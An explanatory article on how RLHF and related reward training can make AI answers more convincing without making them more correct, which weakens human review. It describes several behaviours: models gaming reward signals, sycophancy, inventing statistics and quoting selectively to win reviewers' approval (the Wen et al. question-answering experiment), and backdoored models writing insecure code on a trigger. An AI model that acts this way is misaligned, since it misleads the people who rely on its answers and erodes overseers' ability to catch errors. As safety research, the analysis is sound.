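# Training AI on human approval and the weakening of human review

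## How AI systems are trained on human approval, and what a human reviewer is meant to catch

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to continue text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Developers then adjust them so that their answers score well on some measure of quality, and the best-known measure is whether people approve of them. Human approval also serves as a check after training, when someone reads an answer and decides whether to use it. Training on approval can weaken this check, because people sometimes approve wrong answers, and rewarding approval may favour exactly the mistakes that people miss.

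*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes a programming problem about a queue at a cinema box office. A ticket costs 25 roubles, each person in the queue holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with an empty till. The program has to work out whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change. Human reviewers had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose. One model-written solution to this problem passed all five tests the reviewers tried, even though it was wrong.

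In another case from the same experiment, the program passed all four of the reviewer's tests, and the reviewer felt certain that it was correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem. An earlier version of the same model, from before the training on approval, wrote a program that passed 0% of the full set, but that program failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The earlier program was safer for anyone deciding whether to use the code, because its fault was easier to detect. Wen and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

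### From ratings to a training reward

This kind of training uses a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early and fairly clear example for language models. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and training started from a model that already imitated human-written summaries.

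1. The researchers sample outputs. For each post they gather several candidate summaries, some from the current model, some from its earlier version, some by people.
2. Raters compare the candidates two at a time and say which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the reason for using pairs: when people hand out marks directly, the marks are inconsistent.
3. The researchers fit a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number, and its training makes those numbers predict the raters' choices.
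4. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored higher.

Developers can then repeat the process with new outputs and ratings. They use a reward model because the last step requires scores for far more outputs than anyone could pay people to read.

The link between the ratings and the numbers is worth writing down. If the reward model gives summary A the score r(A) and summary B the score r(B), then its prediction of how often raters prefer A is

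P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. The formula has no term for accuracy. Suppose A reads smoothly but misstates the post, B is clumsy but faithful, and hurried raters choose A 73% of the time. The reward model that best fits their choices will score A one point higher, and the last step of the procedure will push the language model towards similar misstatements.

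*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats training on human feedback as a statistical problem, in which developers infer a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and differ from person to person. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it in much the same way, with a person whose wishes fit some reward function and whose feedback reflects it with random error. Random error shrinks as ratings accumulate, but if most raters make a mistake in the same direction, the reward model only learns that mistake more precisely.

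### Correctness, verdict and reward

Talk of "good outputs" runs together three scores that Wen and colleagues keep apart.

Correctness is whether the output is actually right. A summary is correct if it matches what the post says, and a program is correct if it works on every valid input. Checking this usually takes a thorough set of tests or experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for every output in training.

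The human verdict is one person's conclusion, usually reached under time pressure. It is sometimes wrong, and the mistakes follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

The training reward is the number that the algorithm increases. In RLHF, it is normally the output of a reward model trained to reproduce human verdicts. The reward therefore has the weaknesses of those verdicts, plus any errors the model makes in reproducing them.

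Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its training reward without getting better at the intended task. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people turn it into a target. Both can happen without the system intending anything, if some outputs score higher than they deserve and training makes those outputs more frequent.

When a training reward stops tracking quality, the harm depends on whether human reviewers' judgments still track it. Wen and colleagues list an older case in which developers trained a summarisation system on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could see the problem and reject them. Reviewers are less able to catch the problem when the reward and their own approval rise together while correctness stays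 the same. The model then becomes more convincing when it is wrong, though its developers never aimed for that, which Wen and colleagues call "unintended sophistry".

There is some reason to expect models to mislead human reviewers less often than they engage in ordinary reward hacking, because training exposes them only to the reward and not to the verdicts of the people who later check their work. A trick that works on a reward model might exploit a quirk of that model and fail to fool people. Experiments have to test whether such tricks work on people too.

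### What developers reward in 2026

Developers now train the leading AI systems on several signals, and human ratings are only one of them. Pure RLHF, in which the reward model is built only on human comparisons, is therefore a poor description of current training.

For mathematics and code, much of the reward comes from automatic checks. A script compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the program against test cases. *PaperGym* (2026) calls this approach, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the dominant way of training models to reason. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), rewards from human preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Even when such an outcome exists, developers may also want to reward style, consistency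 or a certain length, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

Where no automatic check exists, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader applies to each answer. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes a version in which each criterion has a weight, the grader marks it as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, if a rubric for a medical answer gives 3 points for naming the right drug, 2 for warning of an interaction and 1 for plain language, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or about 0.67.

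Grading with a rubric is more structured than asking someone which answer they like, but it still measures quality only indirectly. A criterion such as "names the right drug" counts as met when the grader marks it as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the rubric score as a proxy for quality that can be hacked like any other, and *PaperGym* notes that a model in training can exploit the grader's blind spots.

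Developers differ in how much they disclose about their mix of human and automated grading. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most explicit. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it dropped the conventional reward model trained on people's ratings. The language model now grades answers itself, guided by rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to grade and to answer together. The report says this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. The change greatly reduces direct human rating, but some human judgement still enters through the annotations and presumably through the choice of rubrics.

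Anthropic still uses people's preferences in training. The *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions workers on data platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks, and the *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Neither passage gives the share of the reward that comes from such data.

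OpenAI's fullest account of how it rewards models during training is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. It describes a set of weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI's more recent documents give less detail. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on its current flagship, says that the company may train on people's interactions with its products and that experienced professionals helped to create examples of knowledge work, but it does not describe the reward signals. *Safety overview* (2026), on the same model, credits part of an improvement in its behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", without saying what the grading consists of.

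These documents don't reveal how strongly human approval drives a leading model in 2026. Where a thorough automatic check decides the reward, though, an answer that merely looks right earns nothing, so the pressure towards convincing mistakes should be weak. A check that covers only a few inputs can miss mistakes, just as a person who tries only a few inputs can. For advice, essays, research plans and other work that is hard to check automatically, the approval of a person or an AI grader still stands in for correctness. An AI grader may miss mistakes that people would notice, and a human reviewer can still catch those later. But if the grader learned from human judgements, it probably shares some of people's blind spots, and replacing the human rater then changes less than it seems to.

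### The rater and the reviewer

Raters and reviewers do different jobs. A rater judges outputs so that developers can train on the judgements. The rater may be a paid worker who compares two answers or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button. A reviewer, such as a programmer reading a proposed code change or an editor going over a draft, checks a particular output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer's job is to stop a bad output from having effects, and the verdict usually isn't used for training. Sometimes one person does both jobs at once, as when a ChatGPT user accepts an answer, acts on it and clicks thumbs-up.

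Raters' judgements shape the system whose work the reviewer checks, though raters and reviewer may work years apart and never meet. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, training leaves it in place or makes it more common, and if the reviewer tends to miss it too, it gets through. Reviewers are more likely to catch such mistakes if they have something the raters lacked, such as more time, deeper expertise or better tests. The mistakes are most likely to get through when raters and reviewer are all ordinary people in a hurry who check work in the same way.

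This matters because one common design for using AI safely relies mostly on the reviewer. The AI system only answers or proposes, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or writing a patch, and nothing happens until a person accepts the proposal and takes responsibility for the result. This is appealing because a wrong proposal wastes only a little time if somebody rejects it. Wen and colleagues agree that people can prevent harm by rejecting bad outputs once they recognise them, so the design depends on whether they do recognise them. Responsibility gives the reviewer a motive to look carefully, but not the ability to see the fault. In the cinema-queue case, a financial incentive to judge correctly and the means to run the program were not enough.

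The reviewer is meant to catch the mistakes that remain after training. If the training worked as intended, mistakes that raters readily notice have become rare, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that raters tend to overlook.

A reviewer's approval carries information about correctness only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to approve a correct output than a wrong one. A reviewer who approves everything provides no information. Training that rewards approval may make wrong outputs harder to spot, but it may also make them rarer, so that a reviewer who is worse at spotting them still approves fewer mistakes overall. Which effect is larger depends on how often the system is right and on how often people approve its outputs when they are right and when they are wrong.

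## Why training on approval makes a reviewer's approval less informative

Two rates describe how well a reviewer tells correct outputs from wrong ones. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer approves, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer approves. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, half of them correct, and the reviewer approves 400 of the correct ones and 155 of the wrong ones. The true positive rate is then 80% and the false positive rate is 31%.

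Of the 555 approved outputs, 400 are correct, so an approved output has a 72% chance of being correct. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that keeps the system's quality apart from what the reviewer adds. It works with odds, meaning the probability that an output is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. The rule is

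odds of correctness after approval = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

Statisticians call the last factor the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.80/0.31, or about 2.6, so an approval raises the odds from 1 to 2.6, a probability of 72%. When the likelihood ratio is 1, an approval doesn't change the odds.

A reviewer's false positive rate is an average over the wrong outputs the reviewer happens to see, so it depends on the mix of mistakes as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of glaring mistakes and 80% of subtle ones. If 30% of the mistakes are subtle, the false positive rate is 31%. If 90% are subtle, it is 73%, even though the reviewer is working just as carefully. Training can therefore weaken review without affecting the reviewer, by changing which mistakes the reviewer sees.

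### How training changes the mix of outputs

In the standard account of reward training, the model gains from high-scoring outputs and pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The best model is the one with the highest value of

average reward − β × drift.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. A model that hasn't changed has a drift of zero. The number β sets the penalty for drift, so lowering β lets the model move further from where it started for a small gain in reward.

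This problem has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

Here exp(x) means e^x, with e about 2.718, and ∝ means "in proportion to", so the formula multiplies each old probability by its factor and then rescales the results to total 1. At the best model, moving a little probability from one output to another brings no gain, so the extra reward must exactly match the extra penalty. That holds only if reward − β × ln(new probability/old probability) is the same for every output, and rearranging gives the formula.

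The result is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) relates it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses RLHF with the same kind of exponential weighting. He finds that it makes people better off when the objective is stable and matches what they want, but that it can amplify the mismatch when the learned reward differs from true quality.

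The formula multiplies the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities by exp(difference in reward/β). If β is 0.25 and two wrong answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.1, the first becomes about 16 times more common relative to the second.

### A worked example with four kinds of output

The numbers in this example are invented. A model produces four kinds of output, and for each kind, the later reviewer's approval rate is the same as the raters'. The reward for an output is its chance of approval, and β is 0.25.

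| Kind of output | Share before training | Chance of approval (and reward) | exp(reward/0.25) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 40% | 0.9 | 36.6 | 75.7% |
| Correct but awkward | 10% | 0.4 | 4.95 | 2.6% |
| Obviously wrong | 35% | 0.1 | 1.49 | 2.7% |
| Wrong but convincing | 15% | 0.8 | 24.5 | 19.0% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting share times its factor, divided by the sum of the four products, which is about 19.3. For convincing errors, this is 0.15 × 24.5 / 19.3, or 19.0%.

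| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50% | 78% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an approved output is correct | 72% | 82% |
| Chance that a rejected output is correct | 22% | 59% |
| Wrong and approved, as a share of all outputs | 15.5% | 15.5% |

By the usual measure the training worked, since the model's error rate fell from 50% to 22%. Approved outputs also became more reliable, but the reviewer now contributes little to that reliability. Approval used to raise confidence in an output from 50% to 72%, and now it raises it from 78% to 82%. Training can therefore improve the model while weakening the check, and anyone who looks only at how often approved outputs are right will probably miss the weakening.

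Rejections also become less reliable as a sign of error. A rejected output was probably wrong before training but is probably right afterwards, so a user who discards every rejected output loses more right outputs than wrong ones. The wrong outputs that the reviewer stops fall from 34.5% of everything the model produces to 6.2%.

Meanwhile, just as many errors get through, about 155 in every 1,000 outputs. This figure barely changes only because of the numbers chosen here. It would be 165 with β at 1 and 97 with β at 0.1. Still, the model's error rate can fall by more than half without reducing the number of errors that reach the user.

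The false positive rate rose mostly because obvious errors nearly vanished, which is an improvement. They fell from 35% of outputs to 2.7%, while convincing errors rose only from 15% to 19%. If convincing errors had stayed at 15%, the false positive rate would still have reached about 69%. So a higher rate after training doesn't show, on its own, that a model has become more misleading. Wen and colleagues partly account for this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They report rises of 24 percentage points in question answering and 18 in programming, though a re-run has since reversed part of their result.

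Training on approval shifts both wrong and correct outputs towards the kinds that people approve, so the false positive rate and the true positive rate both rise. The likelihood ratio falls only when the false positive rate rises by the larger factor. This is likely when people already approve most correct outputs, because the true positive rate then has little room to rise.

Real reward models produce scores on a different scale from the example's approval chances. Using those scores would change the numbers but still favour the more convincing errors. The example also simplifies real training by keeping the four approval chances fixed, whereas training may make outputs of every kind harder for a person to check.

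### Rater bias and sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this sort of shift happens for sycophancy, the error of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They study the case in which a user states or implies a false belief and the model agrees with it.

They begin with a fixed reward and ask what optimising it does to any trait that a reply either has or lacks. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that have the trait. Let W1 be the average of exp(reward/β) among those replies, W0 the average among the rest, and W the average over all replies. Then

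change in the trait's share = p × (1 − p) × (W1 − W0) / W.

The trait becomes more common exactly when W1 is larger than W0. For the convincing errors in the example above, W1 is 24.5, W0 is 18.4 and W is 19.3, so the formula gives a rise of 4 percentage points, from 15% to 19%. The change also depends on p × (1 − p). If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because it reliably gives the correct facts whatever the user says, optimisation has very little to amplify.

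With weak optimisation, the condition reduces to whether agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. With strong optimisation, the exponential gives the highest-scoring replies most of the weight, so a few of them can change which kind of reply becomes more common. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. At β = 1 the average weights are 2.7 for agreement and 1.2 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. At β = 0.25 they are 55 and about 1,600, so correction does. Stronger optimisation helps in this case, but it would also favour a rare, highly persuasive falsehood. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar condition for best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

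Optimisation only amplifies a bias towards agreement that the reward already has. That bias comes from raters' choices between agreeing and correcting replies. It can be measured by averaging, over all such pairs, the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing replies minus the mean reward for correcting ones, and a positive average means that weak optimisation will increase sycophancy. If the choices don't fit the formula, that conclusion still holds when the average is large compared with the error in the fit.

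Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the tenth has only a 1% chance. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds of winning are about −0.09, which favours correction, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. A simple tally of raters' preferences could therefore be wrong about which kind of reply the reward favours.

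Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because an agreeing reply seems kinder or because they hold the same belief. If shared belief is an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

They did test other parts of the theory. They took factual questions from an existing set of sycophancy tests, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the accuracy-first replies had the higher average on the rest.

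In a second test, the researchers split the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher, then applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

These results are stronger evidence for the amplification step than for the account of where the bias comes from. The same reward model sorted the prompts and later picked the replies, so the second test mainly confirms that the reward model's preferences carry over to another model's writing. The researchers acknowledge that style is a problem in the first test, because instructions to agree also produce a more encouraging tone and the test didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. They also didn't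 measure whether people became worse at spotting the errors, so the link to a reviewer's false positive rate is still inferred from the theory.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops such agreement from becoming more common is β × ln(W1/W0), or zero if W1 is no larger than W0. They prove that this correction gives the model closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. They haven't trained a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement, which the model might learn to fool, and a way to tell during training which of the users' beliefs are false.

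It is easier to keep a bad trait from spreading than to keep the review informative. In the four-type example, the correction would deduct about 0.07 from the convincing errors' reward of 0.8. This would hold them at 15% of outputs, but the reviewer's false positive rate would still climb to 69% because the obvious errors would disappear as before.

### Over-optimised reward models

The worked example assumes that the reward matches the raters' approval exactly. Real reward models only approximate that approval, and the best-known early measurements concern the errors in the approximation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to avoid the cost of collecting huge numbers of human ratings. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward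 models on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and tracked how the gold model scored the language models' outputs.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-N selection, a simple curve fits the results. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, then

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

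where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and declines from there. The researchers chose this curve using data for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Gao and colleagues discuss two causes. The first is noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, picking the highest-scoring outputs partly selects for errors that raised the score, so the true gain is smaller than it appears. But the simple kinds of noise they analyse would not make true quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the reward model scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point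 where length helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. In this setup, the penalty for drift acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the quality reached for a given amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

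*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that learn directly from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The same curve describes how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's output to a human-written one. The problem persisted after a correction for length. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new ratings can slow over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

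Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of preference data. They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. The drift allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, because allowing more wastes effort or does harm. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root-of-log curve fitted well. It also held up when they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. The returns to data are very slow. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take about a trillion.

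In both Aouad and colleagues' experiments and Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the gold model is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out raters choosing answers that only appear to match what the raters want.

Raters' own mistakes can also make correctness rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose people in the four-type example approved convincing errors 95% of the time, slightly more often than convincing correct answers. Correctness would rise from 50% to about 68% at β = 0.25, then drop back to 50% at β = 0.05 and to 18% at β = 0.02, even with a reward model that copied the raters perfectly. This doesn't happen with the original numbers, because convincing correct answers have the highest approval and stronger optimisation keeps favouring them. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the outputs people approve most often are correct,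 which an average approval rate doesn't show. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the question of when optimising an imperfect reward remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

### When the effect should be weak or absent

The damage depends on the reviewer finding the same errors convincing as the raters did. If the raters in the example stay the same but the reviewer has enough expertise to approve only 20% of convincing errors, training raises the reviewer's false positive rate from 13% to 19%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 6.2 to 4.7. After training, an approved output is correct 94% of the time, and approved errors fall from 6.5% to 4.1% of all outputs. If the reviewer were equally likely to miss obvious and convincing errors, the shift from obvious to convincing ones would not change the false positive rate.

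Weaker optimisation also limits the effect. In the original example, the false positive rate rises from 31% to only 33% at β = 5, and to 42% at β = 1, where the likelihood ratio is about 2. But weaker optimisation also produces a worse model. Only 61% of outputs are correct at β = 1, compared with 78% at β = 0.25, so few developers would choose weak training just to keep the reviewer's approval informative.

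Rewarding correctness itself works much better. If every correct output earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns 0, again with β = 0.25, the share of correct outputs rises to 98%. Wrong outputs that the reviewer approves and wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects shrink in the same proportion, so the false positive rate stays at 31% and an approval is as informative as before. Only 0.6% of outputs are both wrong and approved. Shapira and colleagues make the related point that, in tasks with automatic checks, a reward that favours bad outputs results from a mistake in specifying the check.

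The check has to catch the convincing errors. If it catches only the obvious ones, 76% of outputs end up correct and the reviewer's false positive rate reaches 77%. Both figures are slightly worse than with training on approval.

Developers now combine several signals, so a mixed reward is probably closer to current practice. If half the reward in the example comes from approval and half from a perfect check of correctness, 94% of outputs are correct and only 3.1% are both wrong and approved. The reviewer sees far fewer errors than before training, but the false positive rate still rises to 54% and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6.

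## Question answering: an experiment in which approval of wrong answers rose, and its re-run

Only experiments with people can show whether a reviewer's approval loses information in this way. The best-known one was presented by Wen and colleagues in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In the question-answering half of the experiment, training a model on a reward learned from human judgements did not make it more accurate, but reviewers approved its wrong answers far more often. Researchers who later re-ran the experiment found that the model had received only about the first tenth of each text it was questioned on. When they supplied the whole text, used a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose above 70%. The original result is still informative, but about a narrower situation than ordinary RLHF.

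### How the experiment worked

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take most adults around a quarter of an hour to read. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had decided which of four options was right. Wen and colleagues kept only the right option and the wrong option with the most votes. The language model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

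Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate 531 existing answers with their arguments. They then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. In one run, the reward model had learned from an earlier study's collection of people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. In the other, it had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, read answers from two models and pick the better one. The Arena reward reflects what people like in ordinary chat and isn't specific to reading comprehension.

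The reviewers were native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The researchers hired 45, gave each ten practice arguments, and dropped those who did badly, especially anyone who agreed with whatever the model wrote. The remaining 35 probably checked more carefully than a typical user would.

Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer, using the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know whether they were judging the starting model or a trained one, and no reviewer saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so an "unsure" vote counted as a rejection.

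Each comparison used 250 questions. The starting model and the trained model were both right or both wrong on 200 of them, split evenly between the two cases, and only one model was right on the other 50. Wen and colleagues then reweighted the verdicts to match the full dataset. Each false positive rate covers only the roughly 100 questions that both models got wrong.

### Where the extra approvals went

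| | Arena reward | Task-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |

The increases of 23 and 24 points are too large to be sampling noise, since a rate near 50% measured on about 100 wrong answers has a margin of error of roughly ten points. They also weren't caused by a few gullible reviewers, because the error rate rose for 76% of reviewers after the Arena run and for 71% after the task-specific one. Reviewers used the full three minutes for every model, so they didn't spend less time on the trained ones. They also became more certain, giving 100% confidence to more of the wrong answers.

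The published figures are enough to work out how many of the additional approvals went to correct answers. Approved answers are either correct or wrong. Correct answers are either approved or rejected. A reviewer's errors are the wrong answers approved plus the correct answers rejected. If we add the approval rate to the correctness rate and subtract the error rate, everything cancels except the approved correct answers, which appear twice. The same approach works for the approved wrong answers:

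approved and correct = (approval + correctness − error) / 2

approved and wrong = (approval − correctness + error) / 2.

In the Arena run, Wen and colleagues report that approval rose 9.4 points, correctness fell 1.8 and error rose 7.4. Approved correct answers therefore rose by (9.4 − 1.8 − 7.4)/2, or 0.1 points, and approved wrong answers by (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4)/2, or 9.3 points. Reviewers approved about nine more of every 100 answers than before, which a developer tracking only approval would have recorded as a solid improvement, but on balance practically all of the increase was in wrong answers.

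The task-specific run looks worse. Approval rose by 6.0 points and the reviewers' error rate by 15.6, while correctness barely changed. If correctness had not changed at all, the share of answers that were wrong but approved would have risen by 10.8 points. The share that were correct and approved would have fallen by 4.8 points, because reviewers would have rejected more correct answers than before.

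We can also estimate how informative an approval was. About half of the model's answers were correct throughout, so the true positive rate minus the false positive rate roughly equals 1 − 2 × the reviewers' error rate. By this estimate, reviewers approved correct answers about 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and about 4 points more often after the Arena run. Given the reported false positive rates for all wrong answers, the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from about 1.4 to about 1.05, so after training an approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

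After the task-specific run, the gap was about −17 points. Reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, compared with 50% for random guessing. Taken literally, an approval had become weak evidence that the answer was wrong. This conclusion is less certain than the rise in false positives, because the error rate has a margin of error of at least six points and correct answers that left reviewers unsure counted as errors. Still, reviewers might have done better by ignoring the argument, even though they had the passage and a financial stake in the verdict.

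### What made the wrong answers convincing

The starting model already invented evidence, but often badly. Reviewers noticed quotations that were nonsense, had nothing to do with the chosen answer, or supported the other option. After training, the model's invented evidence fitted its answers better. For example, a question about one passage asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read, might achieve. The trained model defended the wrong option, that publishers would receive more money, with fabricated statistics presented as quotations. A reviewer accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The figures were about benefits to national economies, so they wouldn't have shown that publishers gained even if they had been real.

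Other arguments used real text selectively. One question about a science fiction story asked whether the Belphins were robots or an alien race. Both the starting model and the trained one wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. The reviewer of the starting model's argument saw that the quoted passage didn't rule out robots, but the reviewer of the trained model's argument thought it supplied the evidence needed. Selective quotation is harder to catch than invention when time is short, because a reviewer who looks up the quotation will find it.

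The trained models also contradicted themselves less. The starting model sometimes argued at length for one option and then chose the other, which gave reviewers an easy reason to reject the answer. After training, the arguments supported one option throughout, and the remaining errors were more often single bad steps in otherwise orderly reasoning. For example, a trained model asked how hybrid journals differ from fully open-access ones noted that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free, but then concluded that such journals follow "green" open access. The reviewer found the logic reasonable, although "green" open access means that authors deposit copies in a repository.

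Reviewers had been treating signs of a careless argument, such as contradictions and irrelevant quotations, as signs of a wrong answer. The trained models' arguments no longer had these flaws, but their answers were no more accurate, so the false positive rate could rise even if reviewers were just as careful as before.

### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues distinguish their result from earlier work on what they call "intended sophistry", in which researchers made models misleading on purpose to study the behaviour. Some instructed a model to deceive people subtly. Others trained a model to write insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions, or designed rewards that were easy to exploit. These experiments show what a model can do when pushed to mislead, but not whether a developer who only wants good answers will end up with a misleading model. Wen and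 colleagues meant to test that by using what they describe as a "standard RLHF pipeline".

The distinction also matters for detection. An earlier project had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to spot flawed programs written by a model with a planted trigger. It scored 99.3%, where chance would be 50%. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing. A model with a planted trigger may have a recognisable internal state when it is writing something flawed, but a model that has learned what people find convincing need not have one, because nothing in its training separates its correct outputs from the wrong outputs people accept. If that explanation is right, success at catching planted deception is little evidence that a probe can catch this kind of error.

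All this depends on the training having been ordinary, and the re-run cast doubt on that for the question-answering half.

### The re-run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They began by repeating the Arena run with the original code. They posted their findings in December 2025 and presented them at ICLR in 2026.

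At first the re-run reproduced the original result, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter almost every time, answering "A" about 98% of the time in some runs and "B" about 98% of the time in others. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

A model that always answers "B" will be right about half the time on two-option questions, however well it writes, and it has to defend that answer whether or not the passage supports it. This would explain both the flat accuracy and the persuasive arguments for wrong answers. However, Chandna and colleagues observed this bias toward "B" in their own trained models and the released starting model, and didn't examine the original reviewers' verdicts.

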